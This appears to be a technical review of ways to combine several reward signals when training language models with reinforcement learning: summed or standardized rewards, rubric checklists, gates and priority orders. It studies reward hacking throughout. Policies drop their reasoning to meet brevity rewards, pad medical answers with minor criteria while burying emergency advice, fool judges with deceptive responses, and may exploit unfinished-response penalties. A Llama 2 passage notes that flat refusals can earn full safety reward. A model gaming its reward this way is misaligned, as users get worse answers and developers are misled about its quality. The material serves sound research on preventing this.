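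MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues designed to reduce reward hacking, adds each head's standardized scores and uses the total as the advantage. In a group of two responses where one satisfies both heads and the other satisfies neither, the advantages are +2 and −2, instead of GRPO's +1 and −1. *GDPO* describes a similar method that then standardizes the totals again across the whole batch. The extra step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add heads, and training sometimes failed to converge without it.

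This method favors success on whichever head fewer answers in the group satisfy. That can help or hurt correctness, as two groups show. In the group of four from the start of this report, one answer is correct and long, two are wrong and short, and one is wrong and long. In a hypothetical group of eight, four answers are correct and long, one is wrong and short, and three are wrong and long.

| Group | Response | Advantage from the summed heads | Advantage with separate standardization |
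|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers | correct, long | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Four answers | wrong, short | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Eight answers | correct, long | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| Eight answers | wrong, short | +0.77 | +1.65 |

In the group of four, correct answers are rarer than short ones, so separate standardization favors correctness. In the group of eight, the short guess is rarer and gets more than twice the advantage of a correct solution. A shortcut is usually rare when it first appears, which is when this extra reinforcement does the most harm.

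In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed along with the sum. Its pass@4 on Qwen3-4B was 0.217 with the brevity head and 0.021 with the negative-answer head. *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, reported consistent gains over GRPO on similar tasks. One experiment taught models to call external software tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Over five runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper's method raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

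GRPO without division by the standard deviation never learned the format. A likely reason is that the format score varies much less than the correctness score, so it has little influence unless the division enlarges small differences. The division can therefore help a policy learn something the developers want, although it also cancels a small weight on an unwanted shortcut.

In the mathematics experiments of *GDPO*, one head rewarded correct answers and the other rewarded responses of at most 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and separate standardization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped. Correctness then recovered, more strongly with separate standardization. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply even though the average length reward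 stayed near its maximum.

Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made it exceed the limit clearly more often. The researchers concluded that a policy often raises the easier reward first, whatever the weights. They also tried giving the length reward only for correct answers. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to the gate of Li and colleagues with $\lambda = 1$, because the two methods differ only in the scale of the rewards. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

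| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO on the sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate standardization | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate standardization, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Separate standardization without the gate did better than GRPO, but accuracy rose above the starting model's only when the gate was added. The test set has 30 problems, with 16 answers to each, so differences of a few points are uncertain. The gate also increased the share of responses over the length limit, a drawback of letting the policy reason for longer on problems it would otherwise miss.

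### Why one method produces both gains and collapses

The reported gains and collapses conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers used different baselines. *GDPO* compares its method with GRPO on summed rewards, whereas Li and colleagues measure collapse against training on correctness alone. In Li and colleagues' results, MO-GRPO did slightly better than training on the sum in several settings. With the 60-millisecond limit on Qwen3-4B, for example, pass@4 was 0.372 for MO-GRPO and 0.350 for the sum, both below the starting model's 0.459.

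The length limits also differed greatly, from 4,000 tokens in *GDPO* to 200 in the experiments of Li and colleagues. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model in *GDPO* started with 93.6% accuracy, and 74% of its responses were within the limit. At least about 68% of its responses must therefore have been both correct and short enough. For Qwen3-4B in the experiments of Li and colleagues, that share was 0.3%. A capable model can meet a 4,000-token limit mostly by trimming its reasoning, while a weaker model has to leave out most of its reasoning to meet a 200-token limit.

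The two-channel model of Li and colleagues predicts a difference of this kind. Suppose a serious attempt has a 90% chance of earning the primary reward when it doesn't satisfy both heads. With groups of eight, MO-GRPO moves toward the easy action if the chance of satisfying both heads is below about 18%. Above that level, the outcome depends on the starting policy, and one that already favors the serious attempt can keep doing so. At 20%, one such policy stayed with the serious attempt under MO-GRPO but moved to the easy action under GRPO on the summed rewards. If the primary task is harder, this protection requires a higher chance of satisfying both heads. Separate standardization may help when many responses already satisfy both heads, but it doesn't protect a difficult primary head from a shortcut that rarely solves the task.

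### Nine rules on the same tasks

Lu and Jiang studied a less extreme failure, which they call *cross-objective interference*. They say it occurs when one head's score improves while another's falls from its peak by more than random fluctuation and by more than 15% of its range. They compared nine existing methods. Five, including an equally weighted sum, a Lagrangian rule and a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarization, combine or reweight the rewards. The other four combine the gradients, which are the directions in which each reward would change the model's parameters.

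Nearly all the heads were again written rules. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, an accuracy head checked the answer, and a clarity head checked for a marked final answer and signs of step-by-step structure. A conciseness head rewarded responses shorter than the running average of all training responses so far. Unlike a fixed limit, this rule keeps rewarding further shortening, because the average falls as the policy's responses get shorter.

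The researchers trained three small models with each of ten methods, including their own. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the score that fell. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the equal weighted sum. The main experiments used an algorithm related to GRPO. Repeating them with GRPO itself gave a similar result, with interference in 21 of 30 runs.

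To check that training on several rewards was responsible, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each head alone.

| Training signal | Final accuracy | Drop from peak accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| Equal sum of all three | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

The combined run lost more accuracy after its peak than the accuracy-only run, but it still ended far above the starting model's 2%. One possible reason it didn't collapse to two-token answers is that the clarity head required visible steps. If so, a third head can protect the primary one when the shortcut doesn't satisfy the third head. The negative-answer head made matters worse because the same wrong answer could satisfy two heads.

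The damage was greater on some other tasks. Under an equally weighted sum, programs written by an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, and the share that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage score, which measured how much of a reference summary they reproduced, fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

None of the more elaborate rules was reliably better. The following results come from an instruction-following task in which the "helpfulness" head counted words up to 150 and another head checked whether the response obeyed specific instructions.

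| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighted sum | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| Smooth Chebyshev | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| MGDA (combines gradients) | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |

The model trained with the Lagrangian rule followed the most instructions but fell below the rule's minimum of 0.85 for conciseness. Chebyshev scalarization can in theory reach compromises that no weighted sum can, but it produced one-token responses. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the same two rules had the highest final accuracy, about 0.44, but their responses were three to four times as long as those from the researchers' own method. The ranking of the rules therefore depended heavily on the task.

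Methods such as MGDA search for an update that improves every reward at once, which is useful when the rewards' gradients point in opposite directions. Lu and Jiang measured the gradients on three models and found that they mostly pointed in similar or unrelated directions, so the conflict these methods address may not have caused the drop in accuracy. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA's accuracy fell 42 points from its peak, the largest drop of any method.

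Dynamic reward weighting, an earlier method by Lu, Jiang and others, recalculates the weights during training from each head's gradient. On that model, its final accuracy was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for an equal fixed sum. It also did not prevent a drop from 0.67 to 0.51 on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

### Predicting which score will fall

To explain interference, Lu and Jiang proved that for a small training step with a KL penalty, the change in head $m$'s average score is approximately

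$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, R)$$

$R$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is the step size. The covariance is taken over the policy's responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. A head's score rises if responses that score well on it also tend to have a high combined score. This resembles the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues applied to traits, with a head's score in place of a trait.

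The group of four answers from earlier shows how this can change during training. Correctness has a covariance of 0.19 with itself and −0.125 with brevity, so its covariance with an equally weighted sum of the two is about 0.06, and accuracy rises at first. Doubling the weight on brevity makes the covariance −0.06, and accuracy falls. Even with equal weights, the early gain comes from making the long wrong answer less common. Once such answers have disappeared, accuracy stops improving, because every remaining answer satisfies exactly one head, so all the sums are the same and the covariance is zero.

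In practice, the covariance did not reliably predict declines. In the instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of the prompts and did fall slightly. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak, and the coverage of the news summaries collapsed, even though negative covariances were rare in both. Lu and Jiang say such mismatches arise because the law describes only one small step.

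It also can't explain why some models get worse and others don't. Under dynamic weighting, Qwen3-8B-Base improved its accuracy on MATH-500 from 0.31 to 0.80 while its responses became shorter and clearer. When the rewards were summed with equal weights, Ministral-8B's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 0.74 to 0.51. Lu and Jiang therefore also derived conditions under which training reliably approaches the highest combined score. Training is more likely to stall, for example, if the model gives the best response a very low probability or if the updates for different tokens cancel each other out. Even when training reaches the highest combined score, one head may get worse.

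### Raising the weight on a lagging head

The remedy that Lu and Jiang propose, called COVER, monitors the covariance between each head's score and the advantages used in training. If its moving average $\bar c_m$ is below a target $c_m^*$, the method raises that head's weight:

$$\log w_m \leftarrow \log w_m + \eta_w \max(0,\ c_m^* - \bar c_m)$$

The weight never decreases, and when every head is at or above its target, training continues with an ordinary weighted sum. The calculation adds little overhead because it doesn't require a separate gradient for each head.

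The benefit depended on the target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the covariance for accuracy usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets in that range did no better than a fixed equal sum. The covariance never reached a target of 0.40, so the method kept raising the accuracy weight, to 74% of the total. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and its drop from the peak shrank from 0.149 to 0.101, but the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. At such high targets, the method acts much like a schedule that steadily raises the accuracy weight, so a simpler schedule might work as well.

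The method did little harm when the scores were already improving together. On grade-school mathematics problems, its final accuracy was 0.830, compared with 0.848 for the equal sum. It raised the accuracy weight on 77% of training steps, because a head that has stopped improving also has a low covariance.

On the programming task, the method reduced the drop in the test pass rate from 14 to 9 points. On the news summaries, it raised the weight on coverage at every step, to nearly five times the initial value, but coverage still fell to 0.053. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the drop in accuracy and also ended above the equal sum. Lu and Jiang found that the method works best when a score declines gradually, because the weight then has time to adjust.

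## Experiments with checklists, gates and priority orders

Developers often score open-ended work, such as medical advice, with a checklist called a *rubric*. A language model, the judge, marks whether a response meets each criterion. The rubrics in the medical and science experiments below typically have 20 to 30 criteria. Each criterion is a reward head that scores 0 or 1, and the reward is usually the weighted sum of these scores divided by the total weight. Unlike the written rules in most of the previous section's experiments, a judge can also be fooled into marking a criterion as met when it isn't.

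### How easy criteria outweigh an essential one

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The essential criterion, that the response explains when to seek emergency care, has a weight of 5. Nine minor criteria, such as advice on fluids, have a weight of 1 each. A focused response meets the essential criterion and three minor ones, for a reward of 8/14, or 0.57. A padded response leaves out the emergency advice but meets all nine minor criteria, for a reward of 9/14, or 0.64.

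The focused response outscores the padded one only if the essential criterion, which the padded one misses, has a weight above 6. If there were 29 minor criteria, and the padded response met all of them while the focused one still met three, that weight would have to exceed 26. Longer checklists therefore make it easier for a response to compensate for missing the main point by meeting minor criteria.

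Developers can prevent this by grouping criteria that must all be met, or by using the essential criterion as a gate. With grouping, a response earns a group's total weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. For example, one group could contain the essential criterion and the three minor ones that the focused response meets, while the other six minor criteria form two groups of three.

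| Rule | Focused response | Padded response |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Groups that must hold together | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Gate on the essential criterion | 0.57 | 0 |

Grouping works here only because the focused response meets every criterion in its group. If it missed one minor criterion in that group and met one elsewhere, it would score zero under grouping, below the padded response, but would still score 0.57 under the gate.

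### The same criteria, grouped differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the sum itself causes this problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GRPO, using a small model, Doubao-mini, as the judge. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a held-out evaluator.

One measure, *coverage*, is the score on a detailed checklist for each question, similar to the checklists used in training. The other, *appropriateness*, is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched physicians' judgments of such criteria almost as well as the average physician did, with an agreement score of 0.62 compared with 0.65.

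Training the 4B model on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

Judges that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model's answers. In comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%.

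The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. With the summed reward, naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. Even a harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point. When they grouped the same criteria, naming an item no longer increased the reward.

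Their proposed method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care," that cancels the group's credit. If $W_g$ is the total weight of group $g$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is in principle

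$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in g} s_k}{\sum_g W_g}$$

In practice, the judge gives one verdict on each group's description. Because each $s_k$ is 0 or 1, the product within a group equals its minimum, so the rule is a weighted sum of minimums. Meeting one more criterion matters only if the response meets the rest of its group. In a group of four, if the other three criteria are each met independently 90% of the time, meeting the fourth adds the group's weight 73% of the time. That falls to less than 3% if the other three are each met 30% of the time.

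The table gives the 4B results, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
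| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score. The results are therefore stronger evidence against rewarding each criterion separately than for all-or-nothing groups. On the 8B model, ProRubric scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum.

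The other changes to the sum didn't help. One change tripled the weight of critical criteria, which would raise their share of the total from 13.5% to about 38% if all criteria had started with equal weights. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved them. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model.

Stopping early would not have avoided the damage either. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps under the sum, but only to 50.3 under ProRubric.

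ProRubric still left the 4B model well below its starting point on appropriateness. A policy can earn more reward by completing extra groups, and the trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The two judges disagreed about whether the model had improved overall. In comparisons without a checklist, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it only 33% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written the groups, although using another model to write them changed appropriateness by less than two points.

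The weighted sum reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the rewritten descriptions seem to have mattered more there.

### Scoring a random part of the checklist

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the weighted sum but dropped a random part of each checklist at every training step. Many checklists contain the same generic criteria, such as "well-organized," so a policy that finds an easy way to meet one can earn points on almost every prompt. Dropout makes those points less reliable. The method scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same subset of criteria to keep the comparison between them fair.

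They trained three Qwen3 models with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, claude-sonnet-4-6 also scored the policy's answers on separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. With the full checklist, Claude's medical score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined afterward, while gpt-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The next table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

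| Model and subject | Full checklist | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout had little effect on the best score during training and mainly slowed the decline afterward. On the 8B science task, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full checklist and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

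The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from one training run. Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical experiment with 50% dropout twice, and the second run scored 23.1, no better than the full checklist. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Dropping 60% of the medical criteria lowered the 8B model's score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ, also scored below the full checklist, at 27.0.

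Dropping similar criteria together may work better than dropping each one independently, because any near-duplicate that remains can keep rewarding the same shortcut. If three criteria repeat one requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. Block dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons, but the largest gain came from the 4B medical task, where an earlier pair of runs favored independent dropout by 26.2 to 25.1.

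Dropout leaves the incentive to compensate in place. Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over the random subsets and before GRPO's standardization, it only multiplies every response's advantage by the same constant. The padded response to the fever question would still win on average, and at 50% dropout the essential criterion would count in only half the steps. They suggest, as an intuition, that dropout works by making the reward noisier for responses that depend on a single criterion. This may also explain why random dropout failed to prevent the collapse in some of Li and colleagues' experiments.

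The evaluation may also miss some of the harm. Claude was a stronger judge and could catch answers that gpt-4o-mini had overrated. But it scored them with another weighted checklist, so an answer could still make up for missing the main point by meeting many smaller criteria.

### A gate on essential criteria

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to answer questions about images, with rewards based on essential and additional criteria. Each response gets a score from 0 to 1 on every criterion. A gate sets the reward to zero if any essential score is below 0.5 or if two or more essential scores are below 1. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of all the scores.

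The researchers compared this method with training on whether the final answer was correct. On three training sets, it raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. Most answers on these benchmarks have a fixed form that a program can check, and GPT-4o-mini judged the open-ended ones. For both methods, they reported results from the checkpoint that scored best on these same benchmarks, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

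The comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because the new method also added detailed criteria and changed how they were scored. One of these changes affects the gate, because the method stretches each criterion's scores within the group of responses before applying the gate, to make small differences count.

With a threshold of 0.5, the printed formulas turn scores of 0.1 and 0.3 into 0 and 0.5. The better response can then pass the gate even though both did badly. In a group where the scores range from 0.95 to 1, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest stays at 1. A response that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria can then get no reward if other responses score 1. The gate partly ranks responses against each other instead of holding them to a fixed standard.

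### Choosing a teacher by priority

Developers can also use a priority order to decide what a policy should learn from each response. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained several specialists from the same 30-billion-parameter model, each on a different reward. They then trained a student by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes a response and a specialist, acting as its teacher, gives the probabilities it would have assigned to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

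The version with two teachers checks correctness first, then reasoning quality, then conciseness. The reasoning teacher corrects wrong answers and correct answers whose reasoning falls short. The conciseness teacher corrects only answers that pass both of those checks but are less concise than the average response to the same prompt. If an answer passes all three checks, the student gets no correction.

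The conciseness teacher could still undo what the reasoning teacher taught. To prevent this, the method compares their corrections at each token. A correction $d$ lists how much a teacher would raise or lower the log-probability of every possible token, relative to the student's average. If $d$ points against the correction $c$ from a higher-priority teacher, meaning that $\langle d,c\rangle$ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

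$$d \leftarrow d - \frac{\langle d,c\rangle}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

For example, if $d = (2,-1)$ and $c = (0,1)$, the result is $(2,0)$. Jang and colleagues call this step "projection". It is an approximation, so the higher-priority reward can still fall.

They evaluated the models on three sets of mathematics competition problems, with 50 answers per problem. They measured reasoning quality with the same judge-based score they used in training, so accuracy is the only independent measure.

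| Policy | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Reasoning specialist | 74.4% | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| Conciseness specialist | 71.1% | 0.708 | 0.813 |
| Separate standardization, equal weights | 55.9% | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| Separate standardization, weight of 25 on correctness | 70.0% | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Gate on correctness | 73.4% | 0.739 | 0.799 |
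| Distillation by priority | 74.5% | 0.772 | 0.798 |

The clearest result is that equal weights failed. In that run, which used the method from *GDPO*, the average response shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell 15 points below the starting model's. A weight of 25 on correctness prevented most of the damage, and the gate raised accuracy above the starting level.

Distillation was only 1.1 points more accurate than the gate. Its three training runs ranged from 74.1% to 75.1%, and the gate had only one run, so the difference could partly be due to chance. Distillation's advantage in reasoning quality was larger.

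The student also learned little from the conciseness teacher because of how responses were routed, and it ended only slightly more concise than the reasoning specialist. In this version, projection can apply only when a response goes to the conciseness teacher, and it was available for only 0.6% of responses. The priority order therefore made training almost the same as copying the reasoning specialist.

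Jang and colleagues call this problem starvation. If responses pass each check independently 70% of the time, only 24% reach a fifth check. Their second experiment had five rewards and four teachers. The next table shows how much of the best specialist's improvement over the starting model each version kept. A negative number means the version did worse than the starting model.

| Version | Accuracy | Reasoning correctness | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
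|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing and projection | 91% | 89% | −7% | −2% | 28% |
| Routing only | 54% | 70% | −18% | 4% | 40% |
| Random choice of teacher | −54% | −2% | −40% | 54% | 76% |
| Reasoning-correctness specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 8% | −9% | 13% |

Choosing teachers by priority protected accuracy, while choosing them at random favored efficiency and conciseness. Projection also seemed to help, raising the accuracy score from 54% to 91%, but the full 0% to 100% scale covers only about four percentage points of accuracy. The gain is therefore about 1.5 points, and each version was trained only once. The full method preserved the top two abilities but made verification and efficiency slightly worse. The reasoning-correctness specialist alone had a higher average over the five rewards than the full method.

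### A priority order that reverses itself

*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes its reward as lexicographic, but its formula doesn't follow a priority order. The method trains Qwen3-4B to write research proposals and revise them after feedback. A judge marks five primary criteria, including feasibility and a sound method, and four secondary ones, including writing and length. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine.

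The table compares this reward with one that does put the primary criteria first, counting each as five points and each secondary criterion as one.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward in *EvoIdeator* | Five points per primary criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones scores 7, more than one that meets all five primary criteria. Meeting a fourth primary criterion would lower its reward from 7 to 4, because the secondary criteria would no longer count. According to the paper, the secondary criteria provide more frequent feedback early in training, and leaving them out later keeps attention on the primary ones.

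The results don't show how much this mattered. DeepSeek-V3.2, which wasn't the training judge, evaluated proposals for 96 research questions. At most 9% of the trained model's first drafts could have met four primary criteria, because that required either a good problem statement, which only 6% of drafts had, or a good treatment of risks, which only 3% had. The reward for first drafts was therefore almost always a plain count of all nine criteria.

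After one round of feedback, the trained model met an average of 3.2 primary criteria, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. The trained model's average is close to the point where the reward drops, so the formula may have limited the improvement. Only a comparison with a properly ordered reward could show whether it did.

### What gates cost

*EvoIdeator*'s extra feedback was meant to address the lack of training signal when every response in a group fails a strict gate. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the checklist items into a single group, about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses had identical rewards.

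The problem grows with the number of essential criteria. If a policy meets each criterion independently 60% of the time, it meets all of them 22% of the time when there are three and 8% when there are five. The share of eight-response groups with no passing response would rise from 14% with three criteria to 52% with five. Partial credit on the essential criteria would reduce this problem. Distillation avoids it because a teacher can correct every response even when all are wrong, but the teacher must be better than the student.

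The judge's mistakes also matter more under a gate. One wrong mark can remove or restore the whole reward, whereas in a weighted sum it changes the reward only by that criterion's share of the weight. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of individual criteria but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, even though the checklists averaged about three criteria. If errors were independent, a judge with the same accuracy would get all the criteria on a ten-item checklist right only 60% of the time.

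These mistakes can become more common as training changes the policy. In the medical experiments, the researchers compared two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a model from the same family as the training judge. Before training, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, the second judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training on the weighted sum, it did so on nearly half.

A policy may also learn to fool the judge into opening the gate. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. It gave undeserved credit on 11.5% of the criteria for responses without a final answer and on 18.0% for responses designed to deceive it. One such response answered a question about the cheapest book in a list with pages of irrelevant mathematics and never named the book, but a judge that scored the response directly gave it full credit.

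The method reduces this risk by having a language model extract the stated answer without seeing the correct one, then having a program compare the two. For the book question, the model found no answer to extract, so the response got no credit. Without the program, the rate of undeserved credit on deceptive responses rose from 18.0% to 21.2%. The test used prepared responses, so it doesn't show how often a policy would discover these tricks during training.

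In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use software tools safely. A response that broke a non-negotiable criterion received a penalty for that whole area of behavior, such as tool use. They also subtracted 0.6 from the reward when the agent left its reasoning empty, to stop it from skipping the reasoning as an easy way to meet the safety criteria.

Another gate in their reward could be exploited in a similar way. An unfinished response gets −0.5, but a finished one that fails every criterion gets −1 or less. On tasks where it would fail badly, a policy could therefore get a higher reward by running out of tokens. This doesn't seem to have been a major problem in their experiments, since Qwen3-8B's average risk score fell from 52.7% to 15.9% while its tool-use score fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. Developers could prevent it by giving unfinished responses a lower reward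 than the worst finished one.

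## What developers report from full training pipelines

Developers of large models change many things at once, whereas controlled experiments change one rule at a time, usually on small models. Few of these developers publish the formula that combines their rewards. Apart from the mixture of judges that Xu and colleagues tested on Llama 3.0 70B, the published rules are mostly simple. Some switch between scores, some add them up, and some add extra rewards that later fade out.

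### Switching between safety and helpfulness

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives its rule exactly. Two learned reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety ($R_s$) and one for helpfulness ($R_h$). The developers also tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The combined score is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

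On an untagged prompt, a response that scores 0.9 on safety and 0.7 on helpfulness gets a reward of 0.7. One that scores 0.1 on safety and 0.95 on helpfulness gets 0.1. This is close to a priority order with a threshold, because raising safety further above 0.15 doesn't increase the reward. The difference is that lower safety can increase the reward for very unhelpful responses. A response with 0.2 on safety and 0.05 on helpfulness gets 0.05, but if its safety score fell to 0.14, it would get 0.14.

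On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the threshold flagged were unsafe (precision 0.89), but it missed 45% of the unsafe responses (recall 0.55). On an untagged prompt, a missed response would be scored for helpfulness alone. Helpfulness earns nothing on tagged prompts, so a flat refusal, the easy strategy that Bai and colleagues had already seen, can get full marks.

Before training on the combined score, the developers reversed the sigmoid that had limited it to between 0 and 1, standardized the result and subtracted a KL penalty. Reversing the sigmoid turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, so a policy still gains a lot by inflating a score that is already high. The log-sigmoid used by Wang and colleagues shrinks such gains.

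As further safeguards, Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations, used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, and updated the models over several rounds. It also compared its reward models' scores with those of a more general reward model trained on open datasets. Meta saw no divergence between the two sets of scores and suspected that the repeated updates helped. GPT-4 rated Llama 2 less favorably than Meta's reward models did, though the latest version still won more than 60% of its comparisons with ChatGPT. Meta didn't report a run with a weighted sum or a minimum in place of the switch, so the good results don't show whether the switch itself helped.

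### Plain sums in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek added rewards together. For R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained a base model with GRPO on two equally weighted written rules, one rewarding correct answers and the other rewarding putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Li and colleagues, in which equally weighted sums destroyed accuracy. The difference is probably that tags don't interfere with solving a problem, since a policy can use them and still reason for thousands of tokens. Once all 16 responses in a group have the tags, the format head adds the same amount to each reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. Rewards of 2 and 1 then produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. A strict brevity head can't become harmless in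 this way, because the policy has to give up most of its reasoning to satisfy it.

R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, so for R1 the developers added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. When they compared training with and without this reward, it slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because it made the reasoning more readable. The summed reward rarely ranks a wrong answer above a right one. If both use the tags, a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in the target language only ties with a right answer whose reasoning contains none of it. But when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO can turn small differences in the language reward into advantages as large as those from differences in correctness. This may explain part of the drop in performance, though the published comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

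The second stage of reinforcement learning added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

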